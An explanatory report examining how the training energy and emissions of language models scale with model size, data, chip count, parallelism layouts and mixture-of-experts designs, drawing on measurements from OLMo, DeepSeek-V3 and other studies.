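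The 5 GWh energy estimate for that run assumes a realistic schedule of 90 days on 4,096 modules, or 8.8 million module-hours. The developers put the main run itself at around 6 million hours, which they call an underestimate because it excludes failures and downtime. At 560 W per module, 6 million hours would take 3.4 GWh. Even for a well-documented model, the choice of which hours to count can raise the estimate by almost half.

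### The effect of more data

The effect of dataset size (D) should be easier to measure, since a longer run repeats the same steps more times. The Allen Institute has trained several models of about 7 billion parameters on different numbers of tokens. The table gives only GPU energy, to remove differences in overhead and accounting.

| 7-billion-parameter run | GPU | Training tokens | GPU energy (MWh) | MWh per trillion tokens |
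|---|---|---|---|---|
| First OLMo | MI250X | 2.46 trillion | 135 | 55 |
| First OLMo, twin | A100 | 2 trillion | 104 | 52 |
| Unreleased | H100 | 2 trillion | 56 | 28 |
| OLMo, 2024 update | H100 | 3 trillion | 79 | 26 |
| OLMo 2 | H100 | 4.05 trillion | 131 | 32 |
| Olmo 3 | H100 | 6 trillion | 146 | 24 |

Two of the token counts are uncertain. Morrison and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter models on 2, 3 and 4 trillion tokens but don't say which run used which count, so the table pairs larger counts with runs that used more energy. Walsh and colleagues list 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP for the first version of the 2024 update, which would mean about 2.4 trillion tokens, and 33 MWh per trillion tokens instead of 26.

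Comparing runs on different chips gives absurd results. OLMo 2 trained on twice as many tokens as the A100 twin but used only 26% more GPU energy, an elasticity in D of about 0.3. The H100 accounts for most of this, since the unreleased model used about half as much energy per token as the twin. By contrast, the two versions of the first OLMo had very similar energy use per token on chips from rival manufacturers, AMD and NVIDIA. (Their emissions were nothing alike. Groeneveld and colleagues count 70 tCO2e for the one trained in Australia and zero for the one on LUMI, a supercomputer that runs on hydroelectric power, or 3.5 if hydropower has a small footprint of its own.)

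Restricting the comparison to models trained on H100s helps only partly. From the unreleased model to OLMo 2, training tokens doubled and energy rose by a factor of 2.3, which gives an elasticity of 1.2. Some of the energy increase beyond doubling comes from a higher parameter count, since OLMo 2 has a larger vocabulary and the compute that Walsh and colleagues report for it implies about 7.4 billion parameters. From OLMo 2 to Olmo 3, on mostly the same cluster, tokens rose by 48% and energy by 11%.

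Better software is the most likely reason for that last result. Walsh and colleagues describe several ways they kept GPUs from waiting, and they released a second generation of their training code. For example, thousands of processes ran Python's garbage collection, which automatically clears unused memory, at different moments, and each pause held up all the other processes. Running it at the same time in every process made training faster and its speed steadier. Changes like this lower the energy per token without changing N or D.

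Comparing stages of a single model's training avoids most of these problems. After pretraining, each Olmo 3 model went through mid-training, a short stage on selected data. According to Morrison and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter model used 304 MWh for 6 trillion tokens of pretraining and 5.0 MWh for 100 billion tokens of mid-training. Pretraining therefore used about 60 times as much energy for 60 times as many tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter model, energy was less closely proportional to tokens, as the two mid-training runs used about 14% less energy per token than pretraining.

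Estimating energy from GPU-hours alone can also be misleading. Mid-training the smaller model took 24% more GPU-hours per token than pretraining but used the same energy per token, because the GPUs drew about 500 W instead of 621 W. An estimate that assumed 621 W for both stages would have been 24% too high for mid-training.

Training on longer contexts takes more energy per token. In the next stage, the developers extended the amount of text that the models can process at once. Each token then took 37% more energy than in pretraining for the 7-billion-parameter model and 2.2 times as much for the larger one. The extra computation for attention explains at least part of this increase. The stage covered only 50 billion tokens, so it hardly affects the total.

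Meta trained the first 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1 trillion tokens and its Llama 2 successor on 2 trillion, both on A100s. According to figures that Groeneveld and colleagues compiled, GPU energy rose from 33 to 74 MWh, a factor of 2.2. Meta also doubled the context length, but for a model of this shape that adds only 4% to 7% to the operations per token, depending on how one counts attention. Since both energy figures assume 400 W per GPU, the rest of the increase beyond a doubling must come from slower training or from GPU hours spent on something else.

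### Pauses, failed runs and trial models

Training of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 paused whenever the software saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which training can resume. Morrison and colleagues found that the GPUs drew over 600 W while training and just over 100 W during these pauses. A pause therefore wastes less energy than its length suggests, though the GPUs do no useful work during it.

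The sudden drops are a bigger problem for the electricity grid because power stations cannot adjust so quickly. A long run can cause thousands of them. The developers of PyTorch, the software many laboratories use for training, have added a setting for this called PYTORCH_NO_POWERPLANT_BLOWUP. Walsh and colleagues shortened the pauses by copying the model to ordinary memory and writing it to disk while training continued.

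Training failures add energy use that a calculation from the final N and D misses. The 65-billion-parameter K2 model had loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in prediction error. *LLM360 K2* attributes 49.8 tCO2e to dealing with them, on top of 165.9 tCO2e for pretraining. This increased emissions by 30% without adding parameters or useful tokens.

The institute also carried out 813 development runs before and between the final OLMo runs. Morrison and colleagues estimate that these emitted 159 tCO2e, compared with 312 tCO2e for the final training runs. About 70% of the development emissions came from experiments with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The 375 runs at 7 billion parameters used 196 MWh, more than the final training of OLMo 2 at that size. Development emissions depend on model size, because runs of larger models emit more, but they also depend on the number of runs, which neither N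 nor D captures.

Development took 82% of the GPU-hours for Olmo 3. Morrison and colleagues compare this with about 50% in their earlier work, which overstates the earlier share and so understates the increase. In the 2025 study, development produced about half the emissions of final training, or a third of the combined total. It used 680,000 of the 1.65 million GPU-hours, or 41%.

Similarly, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), on the successor to Apertus, estimates 1.1 GWh for the logged production runs, in which the developers trained existing models further, and 5 GWh for all the GPU time allocated to the project. The difference includes some production work missing from the logs, so not all of it is development.

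Manufacturing the hardware added 22 tCO2e to the OLMo models' footprint, bringing the total to 493 tCO2e. Morrison and colleagues assign 0.013 kg of manufacturing emissions to every GPU-hour, whether it was used for a trial or a final run. By comparison, the electricity for a GPU drawing over 600 W on the Texas grid produces about 0.24 kg per hour. Manufacturing makes up a larger share of the emissions when a tiny model underuses its GPUs, because they draw less power while the manufacturing emissions assigned to each hour stay the same.

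## Energy per operation on eight chips and on two thousand

The formula 6ND doesn't account for the number of chips used in training. If each chip kept the same speed and power as a developer added more, the run would finish sooner and use the same total energy. In practice, chips also use energy while moving data and waiting for one another, and the amount depends on the number of chips and how the developer divides the work.

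### Where a chip's energy goes

Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TokenJoule*, estimate the energy of a training step by counting each kind of activity on a chip and multiplying it by its energy cost. They then add static power, which the chip draws even when it has nothing to do:

**energy = sum of (activity × energy per unit) + static power × time**

The table shows the costs they use for the A100, in picojoules (trillionths of a joule).

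| Activity on an A100 | Energy (picojoules) | Relative to one matrix operation |
|---|---|---|
| One operation in a matrix multiplication | 0.70 | 1 |
| One operation of another kind | 12.97 | 19 |
| Moving one byte to or from the on-chip cache | 37.68 | 54 |
| Moving one byte to or from main memory | 104.88 | 150 |
| Sending one byte to another GPU | 64 | 91 |

The predicted energy differed from the measured energy by 3.0% on average across 27 training runs on two to eight A100s, none of which were used to fit the values for energy per operation.

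At these energies per operation, an A100 running at 40% of its peak speed uses about 87 W for matrix arithmetic. That is a quarter of the roughly 340 W that A100s drew while training the K2 model. 6ND can predict energy well only if the rest of the energy use grows in proportion to the arithmetic.

Energy per operation depends largely on how often a chip reuses the data it fetches. Reading a two-byte parameter from main memory takes 210 picojoules, while applying it to one token takes two operations, which use 1.4 picojoules in total. If the chip processes 8,192 tokens together, the arithmetic for that parameter takes about 11,500 picojoules, and the read adds less than 2%. Dividing the same batch of text among more chips gives each chip fewer tokens, so it reuses each parameter less.

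Idle chips also draw power. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded 73 W for an A100 and 126 W for an H100 that had a model loaded but no requests to process. Both figures are about 18% of each chip's maximum power.

*Collecting Infrastructure-Level Measures for Energy Analysis in Modern Computing Infrastructures* (2026) reports the energy used in running trained models rather than training them. When two GPUs in an eight-GPU server ran OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, they used 0.18 Wh per 1,000 tokens, and the six idle GPUs used another 0.08 Wh. Spreading the model over all eight GPUs hardly changed the speed but multiplied the energy used by the active GPUs by 2.33. A larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, ran 20% faster on eight GPUs than on four, with nearly the same energy per token.

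### Data, tensor and pipeline parallelism

Large models need many chips partly because of memory. At two bytes each, 70 billion parameters take up 140 GB, but an H100 has 80 GB. Training also needs memory for intermediate results and for the corrections to each parameter, known as gradients. Developers combine several ways of dividing the work among the chips.

In data parallelism, every GPU has a copy of the model and processes different text. The GPUs then average their gradients so the copies stay identical. A common variant, fully sharded data parallelism, saves memory by storing only a slice of the model on each GPU. The GPUs collect the missing slices from one another when they need them, which takes more communication.

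Tensor parallelism splits each layer's parameters across GPUs. Each GPU computes part of the layer's result, and the GPUs must combine these parts before the next layer can start. Because they do this in every layer, developers usually keep tensor parallelism within one server, where the connections are fastest.

Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a different group of consecutive layers. Later GPUs are idle until the first results reach them, and earlier ones are idle while the later ones finish. Developers shorten these gaps by cutting each batch into small pieces. With p stages and m equal pieces, a GPU works for m of the m + p − 1 time slots in a pass, so four stages and eight pieces leave it idle 27% of the time.

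A GPU can send and receive data while it computes, so communication slows training only when the computation finishes first and the GPU has to wait. Engineers call communication that makes the GPU wait "exposed."

### Fine-tuning on a single server

Two 2026 studies fit formulas to the energy used in fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset) and reach very different conclusions about compute.

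Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *The Energy Consumption of Transformer Fine-Tuning*, used a server with eight RTX 2080 Ti cards, which NVIDIA designed for gaming. The study covers 410 configurations of BERT with 2 to 12 layers. Its formula is:

**energy = constant × C^0.20 × M^0.10 × η^−1.06**

C is training compute. M is memory traffic, estimated from the batch size, text length, model width and number of layers. Parallel efficiency, η, is the speed-up from using several GPUs divided by the number of GPUs. If two GPUs finish 1.6 times as fast as one, η is 0.8. The constant differs between single-GPU, sharded and tensor-parallel runs.

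Taken literally, the exponent of 0.20 means doubling compute raises energy by only 15%. The exponent is below the range of 0.5 to 1 that the paper's theory predicts. The theory lets memory traffic grow with compute, while the fit holds it fixed. Accounting for this difference would raise the exponent to 0.30 at most.

Fixed energy overhead is one likely reason for the low value. The theory assumes this overhead is negligible, but these runs used only about 0.001 to 0.1 kWh, and even 0.1 kWh would power a busy H100 for less than ten minutes. Some of the models were also only 128 numbers wide, far too small to keep a GPU fully occupied.

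The estimate of compute, C, is also a problem because its formula leaves out the width of the feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, even though Zoubeirou a Mayaki varied that width. For a layer with the study's narrowest model width and widest feed-forward block, the parameters would require more than five times as much computation as the formula counts for them. Such errors in C tend to push its fitted exponent towards zero.

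The exponent on efficiency, −1.06, looks more plausible. If each GPU draws constant power, halving parallel efficiency doubles GPU-hours and therefore energy, so the exponent would be exactly −1. However, the efficiency values (η) come from curves fitted to an earlier benchmark, not from timing the BERT runs. The curve for tensor parallelism gives a speed-up of 7.7 on two GPUs, which implies an efficiency of 383%, although the paper defines efficiency as at most 100%.

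The fitted constants are hard to believe as well. At equal compute, memory traffic and efficiency, they imply that sharded training uses about 220 times as much energy as training on a single GPU, and tensor parallelism about 2,100 times as much. A simpler fit to the same data gives about 2.5 and 7 times for an average configuration. The direct comparisons are more useful. Using several GPUs raised total energy, and sharded training used less energy than tensor parallelism.

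The exponent of 0.20 should not be applied to pre-training. It would imply that the larger Olmo 3 model, with 4.6 times the compute of the smaller one, needed only 1.4 times the energy, when the measured ratio was 4.7. Zoubeirou a Mayaki also applies the formula to GPT-3 and gets 17 MWh for sharded training and 696 MWh for tensor parallelism, compared with a reported 1,287 MWh. The calculation assumes 100 trillion tokens per pass through the data, over 300 times as many as GPT-3 trained on. The paper presents these estimates only as an order-of-magnitude check, but they differ from each other by a factor of 40, which makes even that check weak.

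Wang, Singh and colleagues studied models closer to those that developers release. They recorded 1,788 fine-tuning runs, mostly on four data-centre GPUs at a time, and sampled the power every tenth of a second. For runs on H200 GPUs, they found that the energy of one update to the model was:

**energy in joules = 2,176 + 4.52 × trillions of operations**

This straight line explains 99.2% of the variation. It applies to QLoRA, a method that freezes the original parameters in compressed form and trains a small number of added ones.

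Fixed energy use lowers the elasticity of energy with respect to compute most for small jobs, as it probably did for the smallest OLMo models. The elasticity is 0.5 at 481 trillion operations per update, 0.91 at ten times as many and 0.99 at a hundred times as many. A low exponent in a study of small BERT models is therefore consistent with nearly proportional scaling for large ones.

The proportional part is 1.26 kWh per 10¹⁸ operations, about twice the GPU energy per operation in Olmo 3's pre-training. QLoRA has to expand the compressed parameters before using them, and the operation count leaves out this work.

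The same study puts energy per token at 0.115 joules plus 0.0216 joules for every billion parameters. Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters multiplies the energy per token by 6.1, an elasticity of 0.79.

Batch size changes the energy used per token even when N and D stay the same. Fine-tuning took about 2.0 joules per token with one example at a time on each GPU, compared with 0.8 joules with 32 examples. Larger batches spread the fixed energy use over more tokens.

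*Revisiting Training Scale* (Dwyer, 2026) trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 0.5, 1 and 2 million tokens and reported that energy-aware efficiency fell sharply as the token count rose. The efficiency score has the number of tokens in its denominator, so it falls almost by construction and is little evidence of how energy scales with dataset size.

### From 128 to 2,048 GPUs

Pre-training a large model can involve hundreds of servers, and communication between servers is much slower than within one. *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues, 2024) measured how this affects the training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on up to 2,048 H100 GPUs. The experiments used fully sharded data parallelism and gave every GPU two 4,096-token examples per update.

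Up to 128 GPUs, most communication between GPUs overlapped with computation. Going from 128 to 2,048 GPUs lowered each GPU's speed by 37% but its power only from 658 to 620 W. Energy per token therefore rose by half, which raises the total energy of a training run as much as training on 50% more text would.

Each GPU handles roughly the same amount of data per update in both cases, but the software passes the slices of the model around a ring of GPUs, and every extra GPU adds a hop. Going from 128 to 2,048 GPUs makes the ring sixteen times longer while the computation on each GPU takes the same time, so the GPUs spend more time waiting for communication.

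Moving the data itself uses little energy. Two bytes for each of 7 billion parameters, and two more for each gradient, come to 28 GB per update. At the energy per byte that Karfakis and colleagues use for links between A100s, sending this once takes under 2 joules, while a GPU uses several hundred joules per update. The GPUs use nearly all the extra energy while waiting.

GPUs draw much more power while waiting than while idle. If they had dropped to the 126 W of an idle H100 for 37% of the time, average power would have been about 460 W. The measured average was 620 W, which implies that they drew roughly 560 W during that time. A likely reason is that the communication software runs on the GPU and keeps checking whether data has arrived.

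A better division of the work recovers most of the loss. At 2,048 GPUs, adding tensor parallelism raised throughput by 52.6% and power by only 30 W per GPU. The table shows the earlier figures with that gain applied.

| | 128 GPUs, sharded | 2,048 GPUs, sharded | 2,048 GPUs, sharded and tensor-parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per GPU (128 GPUs = 1) | 1 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Power per GPU (W) | 658 | 620 | 650 |
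| Total speed (128 GPUs = 1) | 1 | 10.0 | 15.3 |
| Energy per token (128 GPUs = 1) | 1 | 1.50 | 1.03 |

The 50% increase therefore results from one simple layout and is not inevitable with 2,048 GPUs. Tensor parallelism helps at this scale because it puts GPUs into small groups that share a copy of the model, which shortens the rings. But on the gaming cards in the BERT study, it used more energy than sharding alone, so the best layout depends on the hardware and the size of the job.

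In these tests, the batch grew with the number of GPUs, from about 1 million to 17 million tokens per update. Developers cannot keep enlarging the batch, because beyond some point a larger batch hardly reduces the number of updates a model needs. Fernandez and colleagues therefore also tested a fixed batch of 32 examples. Even with the best layout for each number of GPUs, utilisation fell from 40% on 16 GPUs to under 15% on 256. At roughly constant power, energy per operation therefore rose more than 2.5-fold.

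That is an extreme case, since eight GPUs shared each example at the largest scale. With fixed batches at pre-training scale, utilisation fell by more than 30% between 512 and 2,048 GPUs for both the 7-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model. If power stayed constant, energy per token rose by over 40%. Using a larger model does not prevent this loss of efficiency, because communication grows along with computation.

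In a comparison of models with 1, 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, the larger models had more exposed communication and lower utilisation, even with the best layout for each. This alone would make the elasticity of energy with respect to N slightly greater than 1. The Olmo 3 measurements give an elasticity of 1.02 between 7 and 32 billion parameters, which is consistent with only a small effect of this kind.

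Faster chips can spend a larger share of their time waiting for data. The H100 computes about three times as fast as the A100, but its connections to other chips have improved less. Fernandez and colleagues found that utilisation fell from 60% on A100s to 41% on H100s for the same training workload. At the chips' rated power, the H100 would then use about 19% less energy per operation than the A100, compared with 45% less if utilisation had stayed at 60%.

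All these measurements include only GPU power, over 50 updates per test. They leave out network switches, whose number grows with the cluster, and the pauses and failures of a long run.

Later evidence from the Swiss model *Apertus* covers speed but not power. The developers' estimates of compute and GPU-hours for the main run of the 70-billion-parameter model imply 312 TFLOP/s per chip, compared with about 300 for Olmo 3. Their 90-day schedule, which includes overheads, implies only 212 TFLOP/s. Efficient computation therefore seems possible on thousands of chips, but interruptions can reduce the average speed by a third.

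### Simulating models beyond today's sizes

Researchers can only simulate training runs that are too large for existing clusters. A 2025 simulation covers models with 10¹¹ to 10¹⁵ parameters (N) and sets the number of training tokens (D) at 20 per parameter, a common rule for dividing a compute budget. Compute is then 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², and a scaling law gives the expected loss from N and D.

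The simulation next searches for the division of work among the chips that gives the lowest emissions while finishing within three months. It models the chips' computing speed, memory and connections to each other. It estimates power with a formula fitted to measurements of matrix multiplications on real GPUs, which explains 87% of the variation in those measurements.

The simulation assumes a PUE of 1.1, a carbon intensity of 0.127 kg/kWh and a hardware life of five years. Its embodied emissions include those from a processor, memory and storage for every eight GPUs.

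On NVIDIA's B100 chips, emissions are about two to five times the ideal. The ideal case assumes the fewest possible chips running at their peak speed and power, and counts no emissions from making them. A gap of this size is expected, because a chip that draws full power at 40% utilisation already uses 2.5 times the ideal energy. The gap widens as models grow, because larger models require more communication between chips and leave them waiting for longer.

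Newer chips lower emissions at every size up to about 10¹⁴ parameters, though each generation from the V100 to the B100 brings a smaller saving than the last. Above that size, even chips projected for eight years in the future help little, because they would be idle much of the time. Much larger batches reduce this idle time and lower emissions substantially, but only for models this large.

These results are far from current practice. A model with 10¹⁴ parameters would need 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP under the simulation's rule, nearly 180,000 times as much as Apertus. Finishing in three months would take around 390 million H100s at 40% utilisation. The widening gap at smaller sizes is more relevant to developers, but it also depends on the assumed deadline and batch size.

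The simulation also cannot separate the effect of a larger model from the effect of more data, because D is always 20N.

### A large model on few tokens or a small one on many

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP, and so does training one with 7 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. With the same deadline and the same speed per chip, both also need the same number of chips, so the energy overhead of using a large cluster affects both.

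That overhead makes emissions grow slightly faster than N × D when developers add chips to keep training time constant. In the simple sharded layout, 16 times the compute would take 16 times as many chips and 1.5 times the energy per operation, an elasticity of about 1.15. With tensor parallelism, the elasticity would be only about 1.01. These figures apply whether the extra compute comes from parameters or tokens.

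A larger model is at a disadvantage because it leaves less memory for text on each GPU, so the developer has to split layers among GPUs (tensor parallelism) or discard intermediate results and recompute them. In a simulation of training a 70-billion-parameter model on 64 A100s, Karfakis and colleagues found that doubling each GPU's memory could save 28% of the energy by removing the recomputation and some of the tensor parallelism.

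The smaller model has a different problem on a large cluster, where communication delay takes up a larger share of its training time. With the same batch size, it takes ten times as many updates, each with a tenth of the computation. The amount of data to exchange per update shrinks along with the computation, but the delay from passing messages around thousands of GPUs does not.

A developer who can wait may avoid the extra energy use by training on fewer GPUs. At 300 TFLOP/s each, 128 H100s would train the 7-billion-parameter model in about four months, while 2,048 would take eight days at the same speed per GPU. Based on measurements by Fernandez and colleagues, the 128-GPU run would use a third less electricity than a simple sharded run on 2,048 GPUs, but only about 3% less than one that also used tensor parallelism.

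## Mixture-of-experts models: total and active parameters

The formula C ≈ 6ND assumes that a model uses every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model leaves most of its parameters unused for any given token, so a developer can add parameters without a proportional increase in compute. The total parameter count is therefore a poor guide to the energy used to train such a model.

### How routing works

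A layer in a dense transformer has one feed-forward block, which processes every token after the attention step. A mixture-of-experts layer has many such blocks, called experts. For each token, a small component called the router scores every expert using the numbers that represent the token. Only the highest-scoring experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score.

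DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 256 such experts in most of its layers, plus a shared expert that processes every token. The router picks eight of the 256. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters in total, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) counts the parameters in attention, in any ordinary feed-forward blocks and in the chosen experts as active. Training compute is then:

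**C ≈ 6 × active parameters × D**

For DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens, this gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using total parameters would give 6.0 × 10²⁵, 18 times as much.

Routers can come to favour a few experts. The others then learn little, and if the experts are on different chips, most chips wait for the busiest ones. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven loads to the training loss. DeepSeek relies mainly on adding an adjustable number to each expert's score and lowering that number when the expert has too many tokens.

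### Switch Transformer and GShard

Patterson and colleagues included two of Google's mixture-of-experts models in their 2021 study. GShard translates between languages, and Switch Transformer is a general language model. Google trained both on the same generation of its chips as the dense models T5 and Meena. The emissions in the table don't include credit for clean-energy purchases.

| Model | Total parameters | Share active | Compute (FLOP) | Energy (MWh) | kWh per 10¹⁸ FLOP | tCO2e |
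|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GShard | 619 billion | 0.25% | 1.33 × 10²² | 24 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| T5 | 11 billion | 100% | 4.05 × 10²² | 86 | 2.1 | 47 |
| Switch Transformer | 1,500 billion | 0.10% | 8.22 × 10²² | 179 | 2.2 | 72 |
| Meena | 2.6 billion | 100% | 1.12 × 10²³ | 232 | 2.1 | 96 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 100% | 3.14 × 10²³ | 1,287 | 4.1 | 552 |

Switch Transformer has 136 times as many parameters as T5, but training it took about twice as much compute and energy. Training Meena, the smallest model in the table, took more energy than training either mixture-of-experts model.

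Switch Transformer used 14% as much energy as GPT-3 despite having almost nine times as many parameters. Lower compute accounts for a factor of 3.8 in this saving, and GPT-3's less efficient hardware accounts for the other factor of 1.9. The models also differ in capability, and GShard performs a different task, so these figures don't measure how much energy a mixture of experts saves for the same result.

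The published active shares are rough. A share of 0.10% would mean 1.5 billion active parameters for Switch Transformer. Reaching 8.22 × 10²² FLOP would then take about 9 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as GPT-3 trained on, so the share is probably too low.

### The energy penalty

A better test of the formula compares a mixture-of-experts model with a dense model that has the same number of active parameters. Morrison and colleagues trained both kinds on the same cluster. OLMoE, with 1 billion active and 7 billion total parameters, used 54 MWh for 5 trillion tokens, while the dense OLMo model with 1 billion parameters used 30 MWh for 3 trillion. OLMoE therefore used 10.8 MWh per trillion tokens, 8% more than the dense model's 10 MWh. The researchers think the difference probably comes from the extra computation for routing. Some of it could also come from a slight difference in the number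 of active parameters, since both counts are rounded.

Wang and colleagues suggest a much larger penalty in *Hugging Carbon*. They multiply the compute of mixture-of-experts models by 1.5, a value within the range of 1.4 to 2.0 that they inferred from four other studies. In one of these, Meta's A100s ran at 160 TFLOP/s on a dense model but 115 on a mixture of experts, so the same arithmetic took 1.39 times as long. In another, exchanging tokens between chips took 34% of each training step.

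Choosing the experts takes little arithmetic. In DeepSeek-V3, the router has 1.8 million parameters per layer, less than 0.5% of the number in the nine experts that process each token. Memory access and communication use more energy. Based on Karfakis and colleagues' energy figures for the A100, fetching a dense layer's parameters from main memory adds under 2% to the energy of the arithmetic when a chip processes 8,192 tokens together. With eight of 256 experts active for each token, each expert gets only 256 of those tokens on average, and fetching its parameters would add almost 60%.

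Developers can avoid this by putting different experts on different chips, so that each expert collects tokens from many chips. But each token must then travel to its experts and back in every layer, and the chips may have to wait for it. At two bytes per parameter, OLMoE takes only 14 GB, so a single H100 can hold every expert and tokens don't have to travel between chips. This may be why its penalty looks so small.

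The 8% penalty also depends on which dense model is used for comparison. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo was the exception to the smaller models' pattern. That pattern predicts about 6.6 MWh per trillion tokens for a dense model of this size, and OLMoE used 1.6 times that. The 8% figure is therefore probably too low as a general estimate, and OLMoE may well fall within the range that Wang and colleagues propose.

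However, their range comes from running time and chip speed, and energy doesn't always rise as much as time does. Switch Transformer's chips ran at 34 TFLOP/s, compared with 42 to 46 for the dense models on the same hardware, but they also drew less power, so energy per operation was only about 5% higher.

Even with such a penalty, active parameters predict energy use far better than total parameters. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 used 39 MWh per trillion tokens, 3.6 times as much as OLMoE, although the two models have about the same number of total parameters.

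### DeepSeek-V3: from chip-hours to emissions

DeepSeek reports that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours, including 2.664 million for pre-training. The GPUs were H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. Dividing compute by pre-training GPU-hours gives 343 TFLOP/s per GPU, more than the roughly 300 that H100s reached when training the dense Olmo 3 models.

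Routing may still have added overhead that DeepSeek offset in other ways. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chips can process up to twice as fast as the usual 16-bit ones. It also scheduled nearly all communication to happen during computation.

DeepSeek published the GPU-hours and dollar cost of training, so an emissions estimate requires assumptions about power use and the grid's carbon intensity. Wang and colleagues assume 550 W for an H800 and a PUE of 1.2. The table applies these values with three ways of accounting for the power used by the rest of the server. It also uses two carbon intensities: the world average of 0.445 kg/kWh, and the 0.581 kg/kWh that Yu and colleagues list for GLM-130B, another Chinese model.

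| Equipment counted, with PUE | Energy (MWh) | tCO2e at 0.445 kg/kWh | tCO2e at 0.581 kg/kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs only | 1,840 | 819 | 1,069 |
| GPUs plus the server and network allowances of Wang and colleagues | 2,354 | 1,048 | 1,368 |
| GPUs times 1.74, the factor used for Olmo 3 | 3,202 | 1,425 | 1,860 |

A reasonable estimate is therefore 800 to 1,900 tCO2e. Manufacturing the GPUs would add about 36 tCO2e, at the 0.013 kg per GPU-hour that Morrison and colleagues use. These figures exclude earlier research and trial runs, which DeepSeek does not count in its GPU-hours.

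*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that took 30.84 million H100 hours to train and performed about as well or worse. That is 11.1 times as many hours as DeepSeek-V3 took. Llama has 10.9 times as many active parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the formula also predicts a ratio of about 11. With total parameters, the formula would predict that DeepSeek-V3 took longer to train than Llama. The match is partly luck, because 8-bit arithmetic may have offset the extra time needed for routing. Differences in data and training methods also affect how well the models perform.

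### The best split of a fixed budget

With a fixed compute budget, developers of a dense model must choose how to balance the number of parameters against the number of training tokens. For a mixture-of-experts model, they must also choose the total number of parameters. Researchers study how these choices affect the loss by training many small models and fitting a formula to the results.

Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, trained over 280 models with up to 2.7 billion active and 5 billion total parameters. Each layer had between 1 and 32 experts, and each token used one of them. With a fixed number of experts, their formula for the loss is:

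**L = m × (active parameters)^−μ + n × D^−ν + L0**

The number of experts affects m, n, μ and ν, but not L0. As experts are added, ν rises from 0.197 to 0.265 and μ falls from 0.182 to 0.156, so extra data helps more and extra active parameters help less.

In *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. The table shows the best split in both studies for a budget of 10²² FLOP. The model sizes for Tian and colleagues are compute per token divided by six operations per parameter.

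| Study | Experts | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ludziejewski and colleagues | Dense | 18.8 billion | 89 billion | 5 |
| Ludziejewski and colleagues | 1 of 8 | 14.4 billion | 116 billion | 8 |
| Ludziejewski and colleagues | 1 of 32 | 12.2 billion | 137 billion | 11 |
| Tian and colleagues | Dense | 9.3 billion | 180 billion | 19 |
| Tian and colleagues | 4 of 64, plus 1 shared | 5.2 billion | 323 billion | 63 |

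The two studies' estimates of the best size for a dense model differ by a factor of two, so the absolute numbers are not reliable for choosing a model's size. But both studies found that a mixture-of-experts model should have fewer active parameters than a dense model and train on more tokens.

The best total size, by contrast, rises with the number of experts. The parameter formula of Ludziejewski and colleagues gives a best total size of 82 billion parameters with 8 experts and 266 billion with 32. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) finds the same pattern using a formula from *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025). At each of five budgets, making a smaller share of the model active raised the best total size, reduced the best active size and lowered the loss.

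Studies agree less about how the split should change as compute budgets grow. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) uses a theoretical error bound to derive that the number of training samples should grow faster than the number of active parameters. In the fit by Tian and colleagues, the two grow at almost the same rate, with exponents of 0.49 for tokens and 0.51 for compute per token.

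### Compute saved at equal loss

The coefficients from Ludziejewski and colleagues also give the compute a mixture-of-experts model needs to match the best dense model for a given budget. With 8 experts, it needs 40% less compute than a dense model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP and 49% less than one trained with 10²² FLOP. With 32 experts, it needs 64% and 70% less. The figures for 10²² FLOP are extrapolations, because that budget is about 20 times that of their largest training run.

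Tian and colleagues found larger savings with many small experts. They kept the compute per token constant and varied the number of experts, so the active share ranged from 0.8% to 100%. The lowest share gave the lowest loss at every compute budget they tested, up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Making experts smaller and more numerous also helped, but only up to a point. For a model with 3.1% of its experts active, they predicted a sevenfold saving at 10²² FLOP.

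They tested the prediction with a model that has 0.85 billion active and 17.5 billion total parameters. Trained on the same 1 trillion tokens as a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, it reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute. By the researchers' formulas, both models trained on three to four times the compute-optimal number of tokens, so the comparison seems fair. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) also reports a compute saving of over seven times for the later Ling 2.0 models, which have 3.5% of their experts active.

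Mixture-of-experts models save less energy than compute if each of their operations takes more energy. If each operation takes 1.5 times as much energy, the 49% compute saving from 8 experts becomes a 23% energy saving, and if each takes twice as much, the saving disappears. A sevenfold compute saving would still reduce energy use by a factor of 5 if each operation took 1.4 times as much energy, and by a factor of 3.5 if each took twice as much.

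### Memory and hardware

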